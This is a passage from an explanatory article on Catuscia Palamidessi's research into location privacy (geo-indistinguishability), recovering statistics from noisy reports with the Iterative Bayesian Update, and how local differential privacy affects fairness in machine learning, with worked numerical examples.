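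The user picks a radius r and a level of protection ℓ within it, and sets ε = ℓ/r. With ℓ = ln 4 and r = 200 metres, any given point is at most 4 times as likely to be reported from one place as from another 200 metres away. The limit is 2 for places 100 metres apart and 1,024 for places a kilometre apart. The provider can tell that the user is in Paris but has trouble telling neighbouring streets apart. *On the Anonymization of Differentially Private Location Obfuscation* (2018) notes that this method needs much less noise than local differential privacy.

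An attacker who already knows that the user is within a small area learns little more from the reported location. But background knowledge can still turn an approximate location into an exact one. If the attacker knows that the user is at an airport, the name of the city may be enough to identify which one.

To meet the definition, the phone replaces the true location x₀ with a random point x, drawn with probability density

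(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x₀, x)).

This is the planar Laplace distribution, whose density peaks at the true location and falls equally in all directions. If the user were at x₀′ instead, the distance to x would change by at most d(x₀, x₀′), so the density would change by at most the factor the definition allows. Adding separate Laplace noise to each coordinate would not satisfy the definition.

To draw a point, the phone picks a direction at random, with all directions equally likely, and then a distance, which is at most r with probability 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr). The average distance is 2/ε, or about 290 metres in the café example. The phone then rounds the point to a grid and moves any point outside the service area to the nearest place inside it. Rounding weakens the guarantee slightly, but at the usual computer precision the extra noise needed to make up for it is negligible.

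A list of restaurants centred 290 metres away is not much use, so the app requests a larger area and discards the results the user does not need. In the café example, the false location falls within 690 metres of the true one 95 per cent of the time. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the user, the app therefore requests all those within 990 metres of the false location. It has to fix this radius in advance, because adjusting the circle to include the user would reveal information about the user's true location.

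Andrés and colleagues estimated the extra data using Google's listings. Paris had 137 restaurants per square kilometre, at 0.84 KB each, so a query there needed an extra 318 KB. In Buenos Aires, with 22 restaurants per square kilometre, the same query needed an extra 51 KB. With the strongest protection they considered (ln 2 within 200 metres) and 99 per cent reliability, the extra data in Paris rose to 1.7 MB, which they compared to 35 seconds of YouTube.

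They also compared their noise with other methods on a grid of 81 squares, each 100 metres wide. They set every method to shift the reported location by the same average distance, about 107 metres, and measured the error in an attacker's best guess. Planar Laplace noise protected users better than simple cloaking, which reports only the zone a user is in, and better than an optimised method designed for the wrong prior beliefs. The optimised method did better when its designers knew exactly what the attacker believed, which is seldom possible in practice.

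### Repeated reports and crowded places

The guarantee covers a single report. If a user sends n reports with independent noise, it weakens from ε to nε, as Andrés and colleagues acknowledged. After ten reports from the café, the limit for places 200 metres apart grows from 4 to 4¹⁰, or more than a million. The attacker can average the reported points to estimate the user's true location. Geo-indistinguishability therefore has the same weakness as probable innocence.

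Palamidessi's group responded with a predictive mechanism. The phone predicts its position from earlier reports, for example by assuming the user has not moved. It then runs a noisy test of whether the prediction is close enough. If it is, the phone sends the predicted point, and only the test uses up privacy. Otherwise, it sends a new noisy point. This works well for someone who sits in a café for an hour, but it saves little privacy for someone whose movements are hard to predict.

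Another weakness is that the amount of noise is the same everywhere. Moving a user's reported location by 290 metres hides them among thousands of people in central Paris, but in the countryside theirs may still be the only house around. *Constructing elastic distinguishability metrics for location privacy* (2015), also from Palamidessi's group, suggests a protection radius of 300 metres for a big city. Its elastic metric replaces straight-line distance with one that depends on what is nearby, so that empty areas get more noise and busy areas less. But users can no longer describe their protection by a single radius, and the designers have to decide which map features help hide a user.

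### What ε means for a user

By 2017 developers had built geo-indistinguishability into plugins for browsers and mobile apps. Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, objected that researchers were relying on it without asking how much protection a given ε provides. They imagined an attacker who has narrowed the user's location down to two equally likely places. After seeing the report, this attacker will still be wrong with probability at least

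1/(1 + e^(ε·d)),

where d is the distance between the two places. For ε·d = ln 3 this gives 1/4, the same as for the noisy bit. In the café example, it gives only 1/5 for places 200 metres apart, so the attacker could be right 80 per cent of the time.

Oya and colleagues took an error of at least 40 per cent as a reasonable target. To reach it for places 200 metres apart, planar Laplace noise has to move the user's reported location by a kilometre on average, and by more than 2.3 kilometres in 5 per cent of cases. That may be fine for a weather forecast but not for finding a restaurant. Palamidessi's group had by then developed a remapping step, which uses data on popular places to move the noisy point somewhere more plausible without weakening the guarantee. In tests on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, remapping cut the average displacement by 37 to 47 per cent, but the large displacements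 shrank much less.

Oya and colleagues also found that, for the same average displacement, Gaussian noise or uniform noise in a circle gives the attacker a higher average error than Laplace noise at any useful level of privacy. Laplace noise, however, guarantees a minimum error for every report.

They criticise the numbers people choose more than the definition itself, since they proved that the error bound is equivalent to the definition. They advised configuring it carefully rather than abandoning the idea. Asking for a larger area can also make up for much of the lost accuracy. Based on the 2013 figures for Paris, meeting their 40 per cent target would use roughly 2.5 MB of data per restaurant query, which a modern phone can handle. But this does not help a taxi service, which needs to know where to send the car.

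### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied distance-based privacy beyond restaurant searches. *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (2025) cites work on contact tracing, disguising words in text and assigning jobs to mobile workers. *Channel Chart Location Privacy Based on Geo-Indistinguishability* (2026) applies the idea to maps of users' relative positions that wireless networks derive from radio signals. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) points out that the choice of distance determines what the guarantee protects. Some researchers now use the earth mover's distance for whole collections of records.

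Repeated location reports remain a problem. *DISTA-LP* (2026) cites the group's predictive mechanism and later designs for frequent queries and long-term observation. Some researchers have relaxed the guarantee. The version in *Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) allows a small probability of failure and applies only to places within a set distance of each other.

There is still no agreed safe value of ε. Researchers are now using leakage theory to interpret ε, and *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) proposes a framework, based on quantitative information flow, for local differential privacy.

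## Privacy and fairness in machine learning

Adding random noise to people's data protects their privacy but distorts the statistics a collector wants. Palamidessi won her European Research Council grant, from the 2018 call, to work on this problem in the project HYPATIA (Privacy and Utility Allied), which Inria notes is named after Hypatia of Alexandria. According to *Enhanced data protection security with statistical data collection*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, HYPATIA aims to let people protect their own data without trusting anyone else, keep the data protected when someone combines information from several sources, and offer the best possible trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

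HYPATIA ended on schedule on 30 September 2024. In its final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 4* on CORDIS, the team presents PRIVIC as its central achievement. This method collects noisy data in stages and improves as its estimate of the overall distribution becomes more precise. The team proved that it approaches a mechanism with the best balance of privacy, quality of service and statistical accuracy. Palamidessi's group is also helping the French national institute for demographic studies to anonymise survey databases, and Mário Alvim is applying leakage theory to Brazil's school census. Location Guard, the group's tool for geo-indistinguishability, has more than 300,000 users.

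The team wrote this account itself and is sometimes generous about its own achievements. For example, it attributes Palamidessi's 2022 Grand Prix to HYPATIA's results, although the academy's citation began with her much earlier work on concurrency.

### Recovering statistics from noisy reports

Take the noisy bit again, now with many people who each report theirs truthfully with probability 3/4. If a share θ of the population has the value 1, the expected share of 1s among the reports is

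(3/4)θ + (1/4)(1 − θ) = 1/4 + θ/2.

If 40 per cent of the reports are 1s, solving for θ gives 30 per cent. This method is called matrix inversion, because with more than two values the collector has to invert the matrix of reporting probabilities. It can give impossible answers for small samples. If only 20 per cent of a small group happen to report 1, the estimate of θ is minus 10 per cent.

The Iterative Bayesian Update avoids this. It starts with a guess about the true distribution, uses Bayes' theorem to work out what each report probably means, and averages the results to get a better guess:

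θ_new(x) = Σ_y q(y) · P(y | x)θ(x) / Σ_x′ P(y | x′)θ(x′).

Here q(y) is the share of reports equal to y, and P(y | x) is the probability of reporting y when the truth is x. In the example, the first guess is that half the population has the value 1. Under that guess, a person who reported 1 has the value 1 with probability 3/4, and a person who reported 0 has it with probability 1/4. The new estimate is 0.4 × 3/4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 45 per cent. The next two rounds give about 41 and 39 per cent. The estimates settle at 30 per cent and can never fall below zero.

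Other researchers had introduced the iterative Bayesian update, which is a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to find the explanation that makes the observed data most likely. In *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update and Applications to Mechanisms*, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2019) showed that the existing theory relied on an assumption that typical real datasets violate. They replaced that theory with a general proof of convergence.

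In *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2025) found that the method clearly beats matrix inversion when the noise depends on distance, as in geo-indistinguishability, but performs only about as well with two common mechanisms for local differential privacy. They also pointed out that nobody had proved the method consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the true distribution as more people report. The 2019 proof shows only that the repeated updates converge for a given set of reports.

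### Two definitions of fairness

HYPATIA's stated aims did not include fairness. In November 2019, a month after the project began, Karima Makhlouf and Sami Zhioua gave COMETE a seminar on fairness (LIX, *Intuitive Introduction to Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2019). Both later wrote papers with Palamidessi, who also co-supervised Makhlouf's doctoral thesis.

Most of this work compares how a classifier, a program that makes yes-or-no decisions, treats two groups. Statistical parity requires it to accept both groups at the same rate, while equal opportunity requires this only for the qualified members of each group.

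If two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second are qualified, a classifier that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts all of them in both groups. But its acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points, so it violates statistical parity. It could satisfy parity by accepting 45 per cent of each group, but it would have to reject some qualified people in the first group and accept some unqualified people in the second. Its accuracy would fall from 100 per cent to at most 85 per cent.

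Noise can make such a gap look smaller. Suppose that people report their group truthfully with probability 3/4. Of those who report the first group, 3/4 belong to it and 1/4 belong to the other, so their acceptance rate is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5 per cent. The rate for those who report the second group is 37.5 per cent. An auditor who assumes that the reports are true measures a gap of 15 points, although the classifier has not changed. If the auditor knows how the noise works, they can correct for it, here by doubling the measured gap.

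### When equal opportunity costs accuracy

The classifier in this example is perfectly accurate because it can tell exactly who is qualified. The available data usually leave some doubt, and requiring equal opportunity may then reduce accuracy. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* that, for some data, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is no better than one that gives every applicant the same answer.

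One of their examples amounts to the following 160 applicants. The classifier sees only an applicant's group and one other feature.

| Group | Other feature | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 27 |
| A | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 32 |

Accepting everyone gives the correct decision for 104 applicants, or 65 per cent. The most accurate classifier rejects only the 60 applicants in the first row, most of whom are unqualified. It is correct for 110 applicants, or 68.75 per cent, but it accepts all 62 qualified people in group B and only 15 of the 42 in group A.

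To equalise these rates, the classifier can accept more people from the first row or reject people from group B. Accepting the whole first row loses six correct decisions and means accepting everyone again. Rejecting people from group B reduces accuracy far more, because most of them are qualified. Lowering that group's rate to group A's would leave the classifier right only about 52 per cent of the time. No compromise between the two options is right more than 65 per cent of the time.

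Earlier results of this kind, by Rachel Cummings and colleagues and by Sushant Agarwal, also required the classifier to be differentially private. Pinzón and colleagues showed that, for some data, equal opportunity alone rules out useful accuracy. Their theorem does not establish how common such data are, but they also gave a condition under which fairness and useful accuracy are compatible. In the example, the loss is less than four percentage points because looking at the applicants helped little to begin with.

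### Training on randomised data

Palamidessi's group then studied what happens when people randomise their sensitive data before a model is trained on it. In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023), Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi added noise only to the training data and tested the models on true data. Any change in the gap therefore had to come from the models' decisions, not from mislabelled groups as in the auditor's case.

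They used three American datasets to predict the incomes of 45,849 people, whether 98,739 people in Texas had public health insurance, and the bar exam results of 20,427 law students. They randomised four sensitive attributes in each dataset with seven methods for local differential privacy, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

Fairness generally improved a little. In the income data, strong privacy reduced the gap between men and women in favourable predictions from 37 to about 34 points, and performance dropped by only about one per cent. In the Texas data, however, noise widened the difference in accuracy between groups from 17 to 30 points, in favour of the group that the study treats as unprivileged.

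Arcolezi and colleagues also proposed a new way to divide the privacy budget ε among attributes, giving more to those with more possible values. The attributes in the income data have 122 possible values in total, of which age has 74 and gender has two. With ε = 1, gender's share is about 0.016, so under simple randomisation a gender label is true with probability 0.504, and the model can learn almost nothing from it. This probably explains why the fairness gains in this dataset lasted even when the total ε was large.

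Makhlouf, Arcolezi, Tamara Stefanović and Palamidessi explained the effect mathematically in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2024). They assumed that a model makes whichever decision was more common among past cases with the same group label and the same other features.

Suppose that among people with identical features, past decisions in group A include 40 more acceptances than rejections, while group B has 20 more rejections than acceptances. A model trained on true labels accepts A and rejects B. If labels are true with probability p, the balance for cases labelled B becomes

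p × (−20) + (1 − p) × 40.

At p = 3/4 this is −5, so the model still rejects group B. At p = 0.6 it is +4, and the model accepts both groups. If the numbers are reversed, so that rejections in B outweigh acceptances in A, enough noise makes the model reject both groups, which also closes the gap but leaves nobody in B better off.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi proved that, for people with the same features, noise can shrink the gap or leave it unchanged but never reverse it. The same holds for the overall gap if the other features are unrelated to group membership. It also holds for equal opportunity if past decisions gave people with the same features the same chance of acceptance regardless of group.

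In practice, other features are often correlated with the group, as postcode may be with race. The overall gap can then change direction. In one artificial dataset, a gap of 39 points against one group became 46 points against the other. This can happen when the other features favour the disadvantaged group and only the group label counted against it. By statistical parity, the result is worse, even though the model now treats people with the same features more equally.

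Results on real data mostly matched the theory. In records of 5,915 defendants in Florida, the gap between Black and other defendants in predictions of low risk fell from 21 to 15 points. In the law school data, the racial gap fell from 13 to 9 points. Results for 1,000 German loan applicants were unstable. The theory assumes that the same group is at a disadvantage whatever the other features are, but among applicants with a poor credit history, women had better outcomes than men.

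At ε = 0, randomising the group label is equivalent to deleting it. Most of the fairness gain therefore comes from gradually withholding the label from the model, and the gain depends on what the remaining features reveal.

### Why other researchers found that privacy hurts fairness

Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that differentially private training reduces accuracy more for small or disadvantaged groups. They studied deep learning with a trusted party that holds everyone's true data. Differentially private training limits how much each example can change the model at each step, then adds noise to the change. Accuracy tends to fall more for small groups because the model has few examples of them to learn from.

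In the studies by Palamidessi's group, people randomise selected attributes before anyone collects them, and training then proceeds as usual. This noise mainly hides who belongs to which group, whereas noise added during training makes everything harder to learn. Another difference is that Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared accuracy, while the gains in Palamidessi's studies are mostly in acceptance rates and equal opportunity. The exception in the Texas data was also a difference in accuracy. A model can become less accurate for a minority while accepting its members at a rate closer to the majority's, so the two findings can both be right.

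Training settings also affect the results. Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept the settings that suited the non-private model. Arcolezi and colleagues cite later work by Anderson Santana de Oliveira and others, in which privacy had a negligible effect on fairness once the researchers tuned private and non-private models separately. Still, the claim of "NO disparate impact" in the title of Arcolezi and colleagues' paper is too broad for experiments on three datasets with one type of model.

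### Correcting a biased measurement

Hiding a sensitive attribute through randomisation cannot correct a biased score. *BaBE* (Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi, 2023) gives the example of American health systems that use past medical spending to decide who needs help. Black patients spend less than other patients in the same state of health, partly because they have less money, so these systems underestimate their needs. Health is the explaining variable, meaning the legitimate basis for the decision, but the systems cannot observe it directly.

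BaBE, short for Bayesian Bias Elimination, treats the biased score like a noisy report. It requires the probability of each score given each true value in each group, which researchers might learn from a smaller study with detailed medical tests. It then applies the Iterative Bayesian Update to each group separately, using these probabilities in place of the privacy noise, to get the group's distribution of the true variable. Bayes' theorem then gives the likely true value behind a particular person's score.

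The method assumes that the relation between health and spending stays the same when the researchers move to a new population, though the groups need not be equally healthy. Binkyte and colleagues compared this to diseases and symptoms: lung cancer may cause a cough equally often in two towns, but a cough is more likely to be caused by lung cancer in the more polluted one.

They first tested BaBE on artificial data in which the true value ranged from 0 to 99 and a positive decision required more than 80. The score understated the true value by 20 per cent for one group and overstated it by 2 per cent for the other. Decisions based on the raw score accepted almost no qualified people from the first group, whereas BaBE reduced the equal-opportunity gap to nearly zero. A decision tree trained on data that included the true values did almost as well at first, but it became less accurate than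 BaBE when the distribution in one group changed, while BaBE remained accurate.

They also used 8,243 records from a US health survey, with age in years as the score and an estimate of biological age as the true value. They aimed to identify people with a biological age of at least 75. BaBE again nearly eliminated the gap in equal opportunity between Black and white people, while two methods designed for statistical parity barely changed it. Identifying both groups at equal rates, as statistical parity requires, would have been the wrong goal because Black people in the survey had a higher average biological age than white people of the same age in years.

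The main difficulty with BaBE is that someone has to measure the true variable in at least one population, and any bias in that measurement would carry over to every later use. Different distributions of the true variable can also produce the same scores, in which case the data do not determine a unique answer. Binkyte and colleagues got good results in such cases, but left a systematic study for later.

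### Recent papers and public statements

Palamidessi has continued to work on privacy and fairness since HYPATIA ended. Institut Polytechnique de Paris lists among her 2025 papers *A Bias Injection Technique to Assess the Resilience of Causal Discovery Methods*, written with Martina Cinquini, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Riccardo Guidotti. Causal discovery methods are used to infer from data which variables influence which others. By injecting a known bias into the data, researchers can test how well a method works despite it. This matters for fairness because errors about causes can make discrimination look legitimate, or legitimate differences in treatment look discriminatory.

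In November 2025, Palamidessi published a paper with Kangsoo Jung and Sayan Biswas on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. They looked for ways to reduce this risk in federated clustering, where participants keep their data on their own devices and train shared models in groups with similar data. Other papers from that year deal with estimating the strength of a privacy mechanism from its outputs alone, and with defences against attackers who use patterns in encrypted traffic to identify the websites a person visits.

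She also returned to recovering statistics. *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response*, which she wrote with Carlos Pinzón, Ehab ElSalamouny, Héber Arcolezi and two others, appeared in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, according to Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Arcolezi now leads a project on privacy, usefulness and fairness that runs until 2029.

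Palamidessi's public comments on AI ethics stay close to her research. In *Information Structures for Privacy and Fairness*, a talk on the French academic video site Canal-U, she said that the growing use of big data and machine learning raises ethical issues of privacy and fairness. She argued that the Iterative Bayesian Update with distance-based privacy outperforms the combination of randomised response and algebraic methods, and noted that Google, Apple and Amazon widely use randomised response. She also presented the update as a way to treat disadvantaged groups more fairly. Neither the summary of this talk nor HYPATIA's public reports include a statement from her on wider AI risk or regulation.
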